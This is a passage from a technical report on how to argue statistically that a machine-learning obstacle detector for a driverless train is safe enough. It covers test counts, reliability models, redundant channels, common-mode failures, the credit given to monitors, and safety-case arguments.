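For a bound of 1% and ε = 0.1%, reaching 95% confidence takes this many clean tests:

| Prior confidence that the detector fails on at most 0.1% of demands | Failure-free demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |

With a prior confidence of 50%, the team needs more tests for the Bayesian calculation than for the simple formula, because it is harder to establish how probable it is that this detector meets the target.

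Prior knowledge helps much less with very low rates. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the detector fails at most once in 10⁸ hours would still need about 8.3 million hours without a failure to be 95% confident in a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. That is about 950 years of testing, compared with 3,400 years without the prior knowledge. An assessor who started out 95% confident would need no tests, but the claim would then depend entirely on the prior.

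The prior therefore needs its own evidence. For conventional software, this could come from the development process, mathematical proofs or the record of similar products. It is less clear what would justify 90% confidence in a neural network before any operational test. Dong and colleagues write that some of them had earlier proposed a Bayesian method for road tests of autonomous vehicles without discussing where the prior knowledge would come from. They regard their reliability model as one source.

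### A failure rate built up from small regions

Their model estimates the probability that a network misclassifies the next random input. It works like the table of clear days, night and fog, but with thousands of very small rows. The model divides the space of all possible inputs into cells and adds up

λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

where Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls into cell i, and λᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. There are four steps:

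1. *Divide the inputs.* Real images with different correct labels usually differ by at least some minimum distance. The team makes the cells smaller than this distance, so that every input in a cell should have the same correct label. For example, a slight change in the brightness of a few pixels does not remove a person from the track.
2. *Estimate use.* Kernel density estimation, a standard smoothing method, turns the recorded inputs into an estimate of how often each cell occurs.
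3. *Estimate robustness.* The team draws random inputs from each cell and counts how many the network gets wrong.
4. *Combine.* The team adds up the cells, weighted by use, and calculates an upper bound from the uncertainty of the estimates.

Dong and colleagues demonstrate this on a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a network classifies points on a square. The points could stand for red and green signals. With 62,500 cells, their model gives a misclassification probability of 0.49%. A plain average over all cells gives only 0.30%, because it doesn't give extra weight to cells near the boundary between the classes, where points are common and the network makes most of its mistakes.

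The network's error rate on the test points was 1.8%, almost four times the model's estimate. If the test points follow the operational profile, as the model assumes of its data, both figures estimate the same probability and should be close. Dong and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign that the network is robust, but this does not explain why the estimates differ. Chance could be part of the reason if the test set was small.

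Another possible cause is how the model handles empty cells, which contain no labelled data. It treats the majority vote of the network's own predictions as the correct label, which works if the network is right most of the time. But in the cell around the man crouching in fog, the network may classify the track as clear for nearly every variation of the image. The vote would then make "clear" the correct label, and the model would count almost no failures in the cell where the train hits someone. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such failure regions are a problem and suggest putting more effort into them, for instance by having people label the images.

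The published upper bound also seems inconsistent with the listed variance. The paper lists an estimate of 0.4891%, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.4899%. Its formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, and the square root of 0.000004 is 0.002, so the bound should be about 0.9%. The published bound fits the formula if the variance column contains standard deviations. An assessor would need to know whether it does before using the bound in a safety case.

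### From points to images

Images have far too many possible cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each recorded image into a few numbers, estimate how use is spread across this smaller space, and test inputs close to each image in a random sample. They tried this on two standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object). For each, they compared normal training with adversarial training, which uses images altered slightly to provoke mistakes.

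| Network | Error on test images | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, the two measures rank the networks in opposite orders. Adversarial training nearly doubled the errors on ordinary test images but reduced the estimated probability by more than two thirds. The choice between the networks depends on whether the small variations in the model's cells resemble those that a camera produces in service. The model treats all variations within a cell as equally likely, but those caused by rain on a lens follow a pattern.

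The weights in the version for images may also count common situations twice. Suppose 90 recordings show clear weather and ten show fog, and the two groups fill regions of equal size. If the team samples the recordings evenly, clear weather already makes up 90% of the sample. The formula then gives each clear-weather recording nine times the weight of a fog recording, because it lies in a denser region. This reduces fog's share of the result from 10% to about 1.2%, so a weakness in fog would barely affect it.

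### Two vehicles and a fault tree

Dong and colleagues applied the model to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and then docks by itself. They also connected the failure rate to a hazard analysis there.

The team began with a hazard and operability study. One entry covers a wrong value passed from object detection to obstacle avoidance and path planning, which could make the vehicle navigate erratically, come too close to the equipment or collide with it. The team proposed acoustic guidance, a minimum reliability for the classifier and a larger safety distance whenever the vehicle is uncertain. They then wrote each cause and its consequences as a chain of events and joined the chains into fault trees. In one tree, the top event is the loss of a safe distance, and misclassification is one of the basic events.

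Engineers can use such a tree to work out how often the classifier may fail, given a tolerable probability for the top event. They can then compare this requirement with the reliability model's estimate. That estimate would also supply the missing number for a deficiency in Zeller's trees. In the underwater study, however, the top event had no numerical target. Dong and colleagues suggest basing one on the performance of human divers and remote operators, but they found too little data on it. The study therefore shows how the steps connect but does not establish whether the vehicle is safe enough.

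Its detector, which had to recognise six objects, was YOLOv3, an older version of the network in Zeller's toy rover. With normal training, the detector reached a mean average precision of 0.917 on the test images. Adversarial training lowered this to 0.854, and the precision for the docking cage fell from 0.911 to 0.715. But the estimated probability of misclassification also fell, because the network became more robust to small changes in the images.

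A second study used a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs. Adversarial training lowered the mean precision from 0.988 to 0.801, and the precision for one-way signs from 0.990 to 0.520. Dong and colleagues conclude that the training can harm reliability when it reduces precision this much. A company using adversarial training as a mitigation would have to check its effect on each network, and probably on each kind of object.

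In a further test on CORONET, a tool that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients, the model's estimate agreed with an estimate from 100,000 random samples. This is a useful check of the calculation, but CORONET is a decision tree with 11 inputs, so the result is little evidence that the model's estimates would be accurate for camera images.

Dong and colleagues cover only the classification of an object when it first comes into view, and leave its position, the timing of the detection and tracking for later work. In the underwater study, they also excluded images with more than one kind of object from the reliability estimate. They treat the estimates for different cells as independent, which they admit is hard to justify. They also list several unsolved problems, including how to learn the operational profile from sparse data and how to find the correct labels for unlabelled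 data.

### Performance that varies with the situation

A clean test record does not rule out a high failure rate in rare conditions. Of 299 approaches that match the invented profile, about 15 are in fog. A detector that misses one person in ten in fog still has a 21% chance of passing all 15.

Herd and colleagues address this with CUBICS, a method published in August 2026. It builds on earlier Bayesian work in which failure rates depend on the environment, including a 2025 method by Popov for autonomous vehicles. CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations an engineer can name, such as "fog at dawn or dusk", and counts successes and failures separately for each. It then weights the situations by how often they occur. Each situation is much larger than the cells Dong and colleagues use, and CUBICS counts successes and failures from data with known answers, so it doesn't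 need a vote.

Each count leads to a belief that the component works, a belief that it fails, and a remaining uncertainty. With r successes and s failures,

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The estimated success rate is the belief plus a share of the uncertainty, normally half. More data reduce the uncertainty. If the system is unsure which situation it is in, it splits the observation between the possible situations. For example, if it puts the probability of fog at 80% and of clear air at 20%, a missed person adds 0.8 failures to the fog count and 0.2 to the clear-air count.

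Herd and colleagues first tested the method on a simulation with eight situations and known failure rates. After 5,000 cycles, the estimates had converged towards the true rates, and they were least certain for rare situations. Then they trained YOLOv12, a newer object detector, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled road images. They counted how many people it found in the 10,000 validation images:

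| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The first row alone gives no reason to suspect the result in the last. Under Herd and colleagues' own model, the true share of people found in fog at dawn or dusk probably lies between about 10% and 44%, far below 65% even at the upper end. They describe this as a situation in which performance seems adequate but the data are too few, which understates their result. The 22 people are too few for a precise rate, but they are enough to justify keeping a vehicle out of such fog until someone has investigated.

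When Herd and colleagues recombined the situations, they got the same overall estimate as from the pooled data, but with about 21 times as much uncertainty. They take this as evidence that pooling makes the result look too certain. However, part of the increase comes from the method itself, because every situation starts with its own two imaginary observations. In a simple weighted average, dividing the data into 20 situations therefore raises the uncertainty about 20-fold even if the detector performs equally well in all of them. The differences between the rows are better evidence against pooling than the factor of 21.

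The method also depends on putting each result into the right situation. Herd and colleagues moved some of the clear-day results into other situations and concluded that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations, without creating false precision. But their formulas suggest a greater danger for rare situations. If a weather classifier wrongly assigned 1% of the clear-day results to fog at dawn or dusk, the estimate there would rise from 25% to about 51% and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, making the weakness look smaller and better understood than it is. A team should therefore check the labels of its rarest situations by hand, which takes little time because there are few of them.

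These figures count people in single images, so a 35% miss rate does not mean a car would hit a third of the pedestrians it meets. Herd and colleagues also warn that failures may cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothes at night. They add that old results keep their full weight even if performance has since changed.

For the train, the team could use approaches as its unit and define the situations by weather, light, posture and track shape. Five kinds of weather, three of light, four postures and three track shapes already make 180 situations. Showing a failure probability of at most 1% in each would take 180 × 299, or 53,820, approaches without a miss. The team could save effort by accepting a higher limit in rare situations. A limit of 10% needs only 29 approaches without a miss, and the higher limit hardly affects the average failure rate if the situation is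 rare enough. But a person on the track in those conditions could face ten times the risk.

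## How much risk reduction can a second channel or a monitor be credited with?

Tests can show that a single detector misses at most 1% of obstacles, but no practical number of tests can show the much lower rates needed to meet a limit such as 10⁻⁷ per hour. Engineers try to close this gap by adding a second channel or a monitor. A second channel watches the same track and may report an obstacle that the first one missed. A monitor checks the first channel and raises an alarm when its result looks doubtful. The safety case must state how much each addition reduces the risk, which depends mostly on whether the added part fails in the same situations as the first channel.

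### A freight train with six cameras

Gleirscher and colleagues designed an obstacle detector for a freight train that runs at up to 120 km/h with nobody on board. It uses only cameras. Judging by published reports, they expect any single channel to miss at least 2% of obstacles with present technology, and they calculate with 4%. At two demands a day, one channel would produce

2/24 × 0.04 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻³ misses per hour,

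which is about 33,000 times their limit of 10⁻⁷. Redundancy has to supply the rest.

Each module in the design has two channels. One uses a neural network and the other preferably uses conventional image processing, and each has its own camera, processor board and power supply. A voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If their distances differ, it passes on the shorter one, and if their outputs conflict for long, it signals a fault. Three modules feed another voter, which brakes the train as soon as their reports are no longer unanimous. As long as the voters work, the train hits an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

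The analysis starts with a fault tree for one module, whose top event is a false report of a clear track. One branch covers cases where the channels disagree and the voter handles the disagreement wrongly. Another covers simultaneous failures of both channels in their sensors, image processing or communication links. Gleirscher and colleagues leave out systematic faults in the voter and the other conventional parts because they require developers to build those parts to SIL 4. The tree then contains only hardware faults and failures of the image processing to recognise obstacles.

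### Searching for overlooked kinds of obstacle

To find out how often a real network misses obstacles, they propose a test based on the coupon collector's problem. This is an old puzzle about someone who wants a complete set of picture cards and finds one random card in each packet of cereal. If there are ℓ kinds of card with probabilities p₁ to p_ℓ, the expected number of packets is

E(X) = ∫ [1 − (1 − e^(−p₁x)) · (1 − e^(−p₂x)) · … · (1 − e^(−p_ℓx))] dx

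with the integral running from zero to infinity. For ten equally common cards, this gives about 29 packets.

In the test, the cards are classes of obstacle images. Two images belong to the same class if one can change gradually into the other while the network's output stays the same. The testers draw random obstacle images from a large database until they have seen every known class. They repeat this many times to learn how common each class is and how many draws a complete set usually takes.

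They then suppose there is one more class, made up of obstacles that the network mistakes for empty track. If one obstacle in 1,000 belonged to it, the expected number of draws in the example would rise from 29 to about 1,000, and the testers would need about 3,000 draws for a 95% chance of meeting it. If nothing new turns up in that many draws, the testers can be fairly confident that no overlooked class is that common. For a class ten times rarer, they would need ten times as many draws.

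The method can only find what is in the database, so if nobody photographed a crouching man, no number of draws will produce one. It also works poorly with a miss rate of 4%, because 3,000 draws would include about 120 misses, and the testers could hardly conclude that the network had overlooked nothing. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) address this second problem in a longer report from the same university, *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They let the known classes include some that the network always gets wrong, estimate the miss rate from those, and add the probability that an image belongs to an undiscovered class.

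### Multiplying the miss rates

Gleirscher and colleagues next model one module as a Markov chain. In each cycle, both channels take an image, interpret it and pass on the result, and the voter combines the two results. Each step has some probability of going wrong. A model checker, a program that works through the chain's possible states, calculates how likely the module is to overlook an obstacle without signalling a fault. The two channels' miss rates stay in the result as variables, so engineers can insert measured values later.

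The result turns out to be simple. Sensor and voter faults hardly matter, and the module's failure probability is in effect the product of the two miss rates:

0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016 per demand for one module

0.0016³ ≈ 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ per demand for three modules

2/24 × 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

This is almost 300 times better than the limit. For a single module, the paper reports a hazard rate of 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but its inputs give 2/24 × 0.0016 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error doesn't affect the final figure, which comes directly from 0.0016.

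With six independent channels, each could miss 10% of obstacles and the train would still just meet the limit. Almost all the safety in this calculation therefore comes from multiplying the miss rates, which is valid only if a miss by one channel makes a miss by the others no more likely.

Gleirscher and colleagues point out that EN 50129, the railway standard for electronic signalling systems, accepts redundancy as a safeguard only against random hardware faults. They therefore want to use ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which lets developers include failures due to imperfect machine learning in their model. That makes the calculation admissible, but the developers still have to show that the channels are independent.

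Any of the six channels can also stop the train needlessly. If each channel gives a false alarm once in 1,000 hours, and they do so at different times, the train stops needlessly about every 167 hours. A majority vote among the three modules would prevent most of these stops. But then two modules would be enough to cause a collision, at a rate of

2/24 × 3 × 0.0016² ≈ 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour,

which is over six times the limit even if all the channels are independent. Peleska and colleagues treat false alarms as a question of availability. That is reasonable for a freight train without people on board, but a regional train has standing passengers.

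### Different pixels, same misses

Gleirscher and colleagues recognise that independence needs evidence and propose a statistical test for it. For each test image, an algorithm marks the pixels that were essential to each channel's result. For example, one channel might recognise a person by the head and the other by the legs. A chi-squared test then checks whether the two sets of marked pixels are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure. If they are not, the developers conclude that the two channels miss obstacles independently and multiply their miss rates.

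This conclusion doesn't follow, because fog blurs both the head and the legs, so two channels that rely on different parts of the body can easily miss the same person. The test can also show an association between channels that rarely miss the same people, because both should mark pixels somewhere on any person in the image. A chi-squared test that detects no association doesn't prove independence, because with few images it can fail to detect a weak one.

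Gleirscher and colleagues treat bad weather separately. They expect a camera to detect dense fog because successive images look identical and contain no discernible shapes, and to detect snow or a sandstorm because the image looks like white noise. At least one of the two channels should then signal a fault, which leads to an emergency stop. This works in a white-out, but in thinner fog the rails and signals may still be visible while a man in a grey coat is not. Neither camera then has a fault to report, and the fog, like heavy rain in the fault tree, makes both channels more likely than usual to miss him.

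### Twenty-seven programs with the same mistakes

Software engineers have tested this assumption on ordinary programs. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) traces the idea to 1978 and explains that its cost confined it mostly to safety-critical systems. Now that language models write programs cheaply, people have begun experimenting with it again.

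Knight and Leveson reported the best-known experiment in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities, working separately, each write a program for the same simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

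Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on less than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs, as calculated from the published statistics. Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

Pairs of versions differed widely in how often they failed together. Version 3, from Virginia, and version 12, from Irvine in California, failed together once, which is about what independence predicts. Version 8, also from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed together in the experiment. Using them as redundant channels would have gained nothing over using version 8 alone.

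About half of the faults affected at least two programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Having people write programs separately does not help much if they all make mistakes on the same part of the problem.

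The experiment covers one small program, and Knight and Leveson conclude only that an N-version system may be less reliable than independence predicts, not that the method is useless. The programmers were students, which is a possible objection to the study, but the one with the most experience of real-time systems wrote one of the programs with several shared faults. Some supporters of the method attacked the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

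### Why hard scenes spoil the multiplication

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee published a model that explains such results. Applied to the train, it assigns each scene a miss probability θ, which is the chance that a channel of the given kind misses the obstacle in that scene. A person in a yellow vest on a clear day might have a θ of 0.1%, and a man crouching in fog a θ of 60%. Suppose that once the scene is fixed, the channels really do miss independently. Two channels then both miss with probability θ² in that scene. Averaged over all scenes, this is

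E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product that Gleirscher and colleagues use. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies between scenes and is zero only if all scenes are equally hard. Otherwise, the probability that two channels of this kind both miss an obstacle is higher than the product, even though neither channel influences the other.

For an illustration, suppose that 90% of scenes have a miss rate of 1% and the other 10% have a miss rate of 31%. The average is

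0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.04,

the same 4% as in the freight study. But the chance of a joint miss grows with every added channel, compared with the independent case:

| Channels | All miss if independent | All miss with hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.97% |
| 6 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 6, per hour at two demands a day | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

The train now exceeds the limit by a factor of 74, although no channel has become worse on average. If five channels have missed an obstacle, the scene is almost certainly one of the hard ones, so the sixth channel has a 31% chance of missing it instead of 4%. Each additional channel then reduces the risk by a factor of about three instead of 25, and it would take ten channels to meet the limit.

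Improving detection in the hard scenes is much more effective. If better training data lowered the miss rate in those scenes from 31% to 10%, all six channels would miss the same obstacle about 8.3 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, one-twelfth of the limit.

The model assumes that the same scenes are hard for every channel. If two channels work differently, each has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Suppose a camera misses 31% of people in the tenth of scenes with fog, a radar misses 31% in a different tenth with steel bridges, and both miss 1% elsewhere. If fog and bridges never coincide, the two miss the same person in 0.07% of scenes, less than half the rate expected if their misses were independent. This is the best argument for adding a radar instead of another camera. The advantage shrinks if fog and bridges sometimes coincide.

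### Do today's vision models make the same mistakes?

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) reports on six vision-language models, which answer questions about images or describe them. In some examples, three separately trained models gave the same wrong answer with high confidence while largely ignoring the image, even though they encode images in different ways. These examples are a selection, so they show that shared errors happen but not how often. But the broader pattern of confident mistakes with little use of the image looked similar in all six models.

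*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compares models' descriptions of scenes with those written by people. Older models overlooked significantly more objects in one collection of scenes than in another, which is the kind of variation that Eckhardt and Lee's model describes. Newer models found the relevant objects in most cases in both collections. This is encouraging, because reducing misses in hard scenes matters a lot when several channels work together. However, detecting a person half hidden by fog at 600 metres is a different task from finding the objects someone would mention when describing a photograph.

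None of this provides a joint miss rate for two detectors on a train, so a team has to measure it. The simplest way is to count the people both channels miss. Suppose the team stages 1,000 approaches and each channel misses 40 people. If the channels are independent, both should miss the same person about 1.6 times. In the example with hard scenes, the expected number is 9.7. If the team decides in advance to reject independence at five or more joint misses, it will wrongly reject it about 2% of the time when the channels are independent and correctly reject it more than 95% of the time in the hard-scenes example.

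The team can also use this count to justify a credit for the second channel. With ten joint misses in 1,000 approaches, the 95% upper bound on the joint miss rate is about 1.7%. The team can then claim that the second channel reduces the miss rate from 4% to 1.7%, a factor of a little over two. Multiplying the two channels' miss rates would have given a factor of 25.

Counting is no longer practical with six channels, because supporting the 10⁻⁷ limit at two demands a day would again take about 2.5 million approaches. The team wanted the redundancy to avoid that many tests. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli see the same difficulty with separately written programs and consider the subjective arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

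### How much does a monitor catch?

A monitor only has to flag when the detector may be wrong, without finding the obstacle itself. Thomas and Conrad list several designs, such as a conventional component that checks a learned one, a test for inputs that differ from the training data, and a comparison with maps and satellite positions.

If the detector misses a share p of obstacles and the monitor catches a share c of those misses, the remaining miss rate is

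p(1 − c)

The difficulty is in estimating c, which must be the share of the detector's actual misses that the monitor catches in time for the train to react. Suppose the detector misses 4% of people and the monitor caught 45 of 50 recorded misses. The estimate of c is then 90%, which leaves a miss rate of 0.4%. But with only 50 misses, c could be as low as about 80% at 95% confidence. That would leave a miss rate of 0.8%, only slightly below a 1% target.

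To collect 50 misses from a detector that misses 4% of people, the team needs about 1,250 approaches. If it reduces the miss rate to 1%, it needs 5,000. So as the detector improves, the team needs more approaches to find out whether the monitor works.

The 4% is also an estimate, and two separate 95% bounds together guarantee only 90% confidence. It is easier to count the approaches in which the detector missed the person and the monitor gave no alarm. This example has five in 1,250, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.84% on their rate.

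Whether c will be the same in service depends on which misses the team collected. *FailBench* (2026) examines vision-language models that judge whether a robot has completed its task, which is a monitor's job. The models mostly detected when the robot picked up the wrong object but mostly missed physical failures, such as a gripper that closed on nothing. These observations come from an informal inspection of a small share of the errors, so they don't supply a figure for c, but they illustrate why a single figure may mislead. If 40 of the train's 50 recorded misses involved a dirty lens, and the monitor caught all of those, it caught only five of the other ten.

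Many monitors use the network's own confidence. This helps with the man in the fog if his score is close to the threshold, but not if the network gives high confidence to a clear track. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* reports such confident errors in cases where a second measure showed that the model was barely using the image. A monitor that used only confidence would miss them. The paper proposes combining the two measures, each of which would catch some errors that the other misses.

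A monitor must also be selective. One that raised an alarm on a random 20% of approaches would catch 20% of the misses, so a high c is meaningful only if the monitor rarely raises an alarm when the detector is right.

### Combining the monitor with the test results

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) combine test results, monitors and other influences in one calculation. They belong to the German group that proposed using a fixed target and ALARP together to argue safety, and this calculation supports the fixed-target argument.

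Their example is a car that must recognise stop signs in Germany. It may miss a sign without warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and they want 99.99% confidence in each statistical estimate. If they rely on tests alone, the network must miss fewer than 149 signs in 100,000 representative images of stop signs. This limit is lower than 200, which would be 0.2%, to allow for chance.

Next, they consider that someone may use the car outside the conditions for which the developers tested it, for example across the French border or after a redesign of the sign. Nobody can test all such conditions, so they assume the worst, that the network always fails there. With q as the share of uses outside the tested conditions, the rate of misses without warning is at most

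p(1 − q)(1 − c) + q

Here p is the upper bound from the tests and c is the lower bound for the monitor. (The formula that Kläs and colleagues print subtracts slightly more, but the difference is negligible for their numbers.)

The monitor estimates at runtime how uncertain each result is and flags doubtful ones, so that the car can slow down, switch to a simpler but proven algorithm or hand over to a driver. In the example, it catches 85 of about 200 misses, or more than 42%, but Kläs and colleagues credit it with only 30% at 99.99% confidence.

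Some uses outside the tested conditions are easy to detect. They assume that half of them occur outside Germany and that satellite positioning recognises 99% of these. Finally, they allow for wrong labels in the test data. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, they assume that each of these hides a real miss. The permitted miss rate in the tests changes at each step:

| What the calculation includes | Permitted miss rate in the tests |
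|---|---|
| Tests only | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses are outside the tested conditions | 0.15% |
| The monitor catches 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| Satellite positioning detects journeys abroad | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the labels are wrong | 0.15% |

The wrong labels more than cancel the monitor's gain, so a team with a limited budget might do better to have a second person check the labels than to build a better monitor. For the train, q matters most. If one obstacle in 100 appeared in conditions outside the operational design domain, and nothing detected this, those cases would use up the whole 1% allowance even if the detector made no mistakes inside that domain.

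Kläs and colleagues warn against giving numerical credit to the more sophisticated methods that try to recognise any unfamiliar input. Developers can measure how often such a method raises a false alarm on familiar images, but not how many unfamiliar ones it catches, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions. Kläs and colleagues still recommend these methods as a last line of defence. The numbers in the example are invented, and at the time of publication the team had not yet applied the calculation to a real system.

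### Keeping the train out of difficult conditions

If a few hard scenes cause most of the joint misses, the team can also keep the train out of them. In the illustration with six channels, the easy scenes contribute almost nothing to the hazard rate. The train would meet the 10⁻⁷ limit if it recognised and avoided 73 out of every 74 hard scenes, provided the one it failed to recognise was no harder than the rest. It could then meet the limit without the four additional channels. Recognising hard scenes takes a sensor that, like the rain gauge, does not rely on the affected camera, such as a visibility sensor beside the line.

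In poor conditions, a system can sometimes slow down instead of stopping. The train in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 400 metres to stop, and a person is normally visible to it at 600 metres. If fog halves this range to 300 metres, the train can no longer stop in time. At half the speed, its braking distance falls to about 100 metres, which leaves 200 metres for detection. The train covers that distance in 20 seconds, so the network gets 200 images instead of the usual 100. The images are worse in fog, however, so the team still needs to test in fog at the lower speed.

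When slowing down isn't enough, or the monitor finds a fault, the usual fallback is to stop. Stopping keeps the train from running anyone over, but it causes hazards beyond the falls from hard braking. A train that stops in a tunnel is hard to evacuate if there is smoke, and one that stops on a level crossing may block an ambulance. Passengers left without information for an hour may force the doors and walk along the neighbouring track. The team has to enter these hazards in the hazard record and choose where the train may stop, which could mean letting it continue slowly to the next platform.

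How often the fallback operates matters as much as how well it works. Suppose a train fleet runs 500,000 hours a year and meets one obstacle per 8,760 hours, or about 57 a year. A detector with a 4% miss rate would miss 2.3 of them, and a monitor that catches 80% of those misses would prevent at most 1.8 collisions a year. If the monitor also gives a false alarm every 500 hours, it causes 1,000 needless emergency stops a year. If one emergency stop in 200 seriously injures a passenger, the monitor causes five serious injuries a year, which the formula p(1 − c) leaves out. The team could respond by making the train brake more gently when only the monitor signals an obstacle, as long as the train can still stop in time.

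In some designs, a person takes over a stopped train and drives it remotely. That person needs a clear view of the track, and fog obscures the view on their screen too. Fog also tends to cover a whole valley. If it stops 20 trains within ten minutes and the control centre has three operators, most of the trains will have to wait, even if the safety case shows that the fallback works for a single train.

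## What can be argued about machine-learning deficiencies that have no failure rate?

Some deficiencies never get a failure rate. A team may know that its network performs badly when low winter sun reflects off wet rails, but have only a dozen recordings of those conditions. The deficiency still appears in the cut sets of a Component Fault and Deficiency Tree, so the developers must address it in the safety case. Engineers had a similar problem with ordinary software long before they used neural networks.

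### How standards deal with mistakes in software

Functional safety standards limit how often hardware may fail at random, but they set no such limit for mistakes in a program. If a brake controller has to meet SIL 3, its engineers estimate how often its chips and relays will fail dangerously and compare the result with 10⁻⁷ per hour. They don't estimate a rate for programming mistakes, such as swapping the braking distances for wet and dry rails. These are systematic faults, which engineers try to prevent by developing the software carefully.

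The SIL determines how careful engineers have to be. Adler and Klaes (2022) describe the procedure in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*. Engineers rate the risk of a failure and look up the corresponding SIL. Tables in the standard then list measures for each step of development. Different combinations of measures can satisfy the same level, so engineers have some choice.

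A developer who applies the measures for SIL 3 has followed the rules for SIL 3 but has not shown that the program fails less than once in ten million hours. Adler and Klaes point out that the standards contain no metric for how effective the software measures are. Assessors accept the measures anyway, mainly because engineers have decades of experience with programs developed this way.

### Why new tables would not be enough

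Adler and Klaes see obstacles to adding tables for machine learning to the standards, where one row might recommend balanced training data at SIL 2 and require it at SIL 3. One is that the new measures should be as effective for networks as the old ones are for programs, but nobody has stated how effective the old ones are.

If the standards instead applied the numerical limits for hardware to the network, a network performing a SIL 4 function would be allowed to fail on at most one demand in 10,000. Adler and Klaes estimate that, even when developers have applied many of the usual measures, learned models misclassify between one input in ten and one in 1,000 on common tasks, which is at least ten times that limit.

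These figures date from 2022 and concern single classifications, so they are only a rough guide to a detector that combines 100 images. Even for a modest target, such as a 1% probability of failure on demand, a team could not determine from a table of measures whether its network misses 1% of people or 5%.

Adler and Klaes therefore propose that developers argue case by case that the measures they chose are sufficient. The proposal comes from ExamAI, a German project on testing and auditing AI. It suggests a general structure with four claims:

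1. Conventional software could not reasonably do the learned model's job.
2. The engineers have limited the consequences of the model's failures as far as reasonably practicable.
3. They have made dangerous failures as unlikely as reasonably practicable.
4. The remaining probability of failure meets a target.

Claim 1 would rule out using a camera and a network to estimate the train's speed when a wheel sensor can measure it. Claim 2 would require something like a plausibility check on the network's output. Claims 3 and 4 are the two acceptance criteria that German researchers proposed in 2021.

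The main advantage of an explicit argument is that it makes the reasoning visible. Under a standard based on tables, an auditor can check that every required document exists, but nobody has to explain why those documents show that the system is safe. Adler and Klaes consider this a problem when the standard's assumptions no longer hold. One such assumption is that safety functions are simple, which is true of a light barrier that switches off a machine but not of a detector that has to recognise people in any weather.

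Adler and Klaes discussed the proposal with experts from industry, accident insurance and standardisation, and several difficulties came up. Two auditors could judge the same argument differently, because there are no objective criteria for accepting one. Few people know both safety engineering and data science well. Suppliers may have to reveal trade secrets. A checklist can also be faster and cheaper than an argument.

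The proposal also gives a team no way to support claim 4 for a deficiency without a failure rate, such as the glare from wet rails, because that claim requires a number. The team can still support claim 3 by showing what it did about the glare.

### Tracing a collision back to its cause

To argue that a measure is sufficient, a team has to explain how it affects the hazard. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adapts the older chain of fault, error and failure for this purpose. For the man crouching in fog, the chain could look like this:

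| Link | Example |
|---|---|
| Cause | The training data contain hardly any crouching people |
| Insufficiency | The network gives low scores to low, grey shapes |
| Triggering condition | Fog at dusk |
| Error | The network gives the man a score of 0.3 |
| Missing correction | No later check overrides the result |
| Failure | The detector reports a clear track |

The chain shows where each measure takes effect. Adding images of crouching people addresses the cause, so it helps only with that weakness. A comparison with radar data can correct the error whatever its cause.

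Burton divides the evidence for a learned component into four categories:

- *Measured failure rate.* The team tests the component on a representative sample of inputs.
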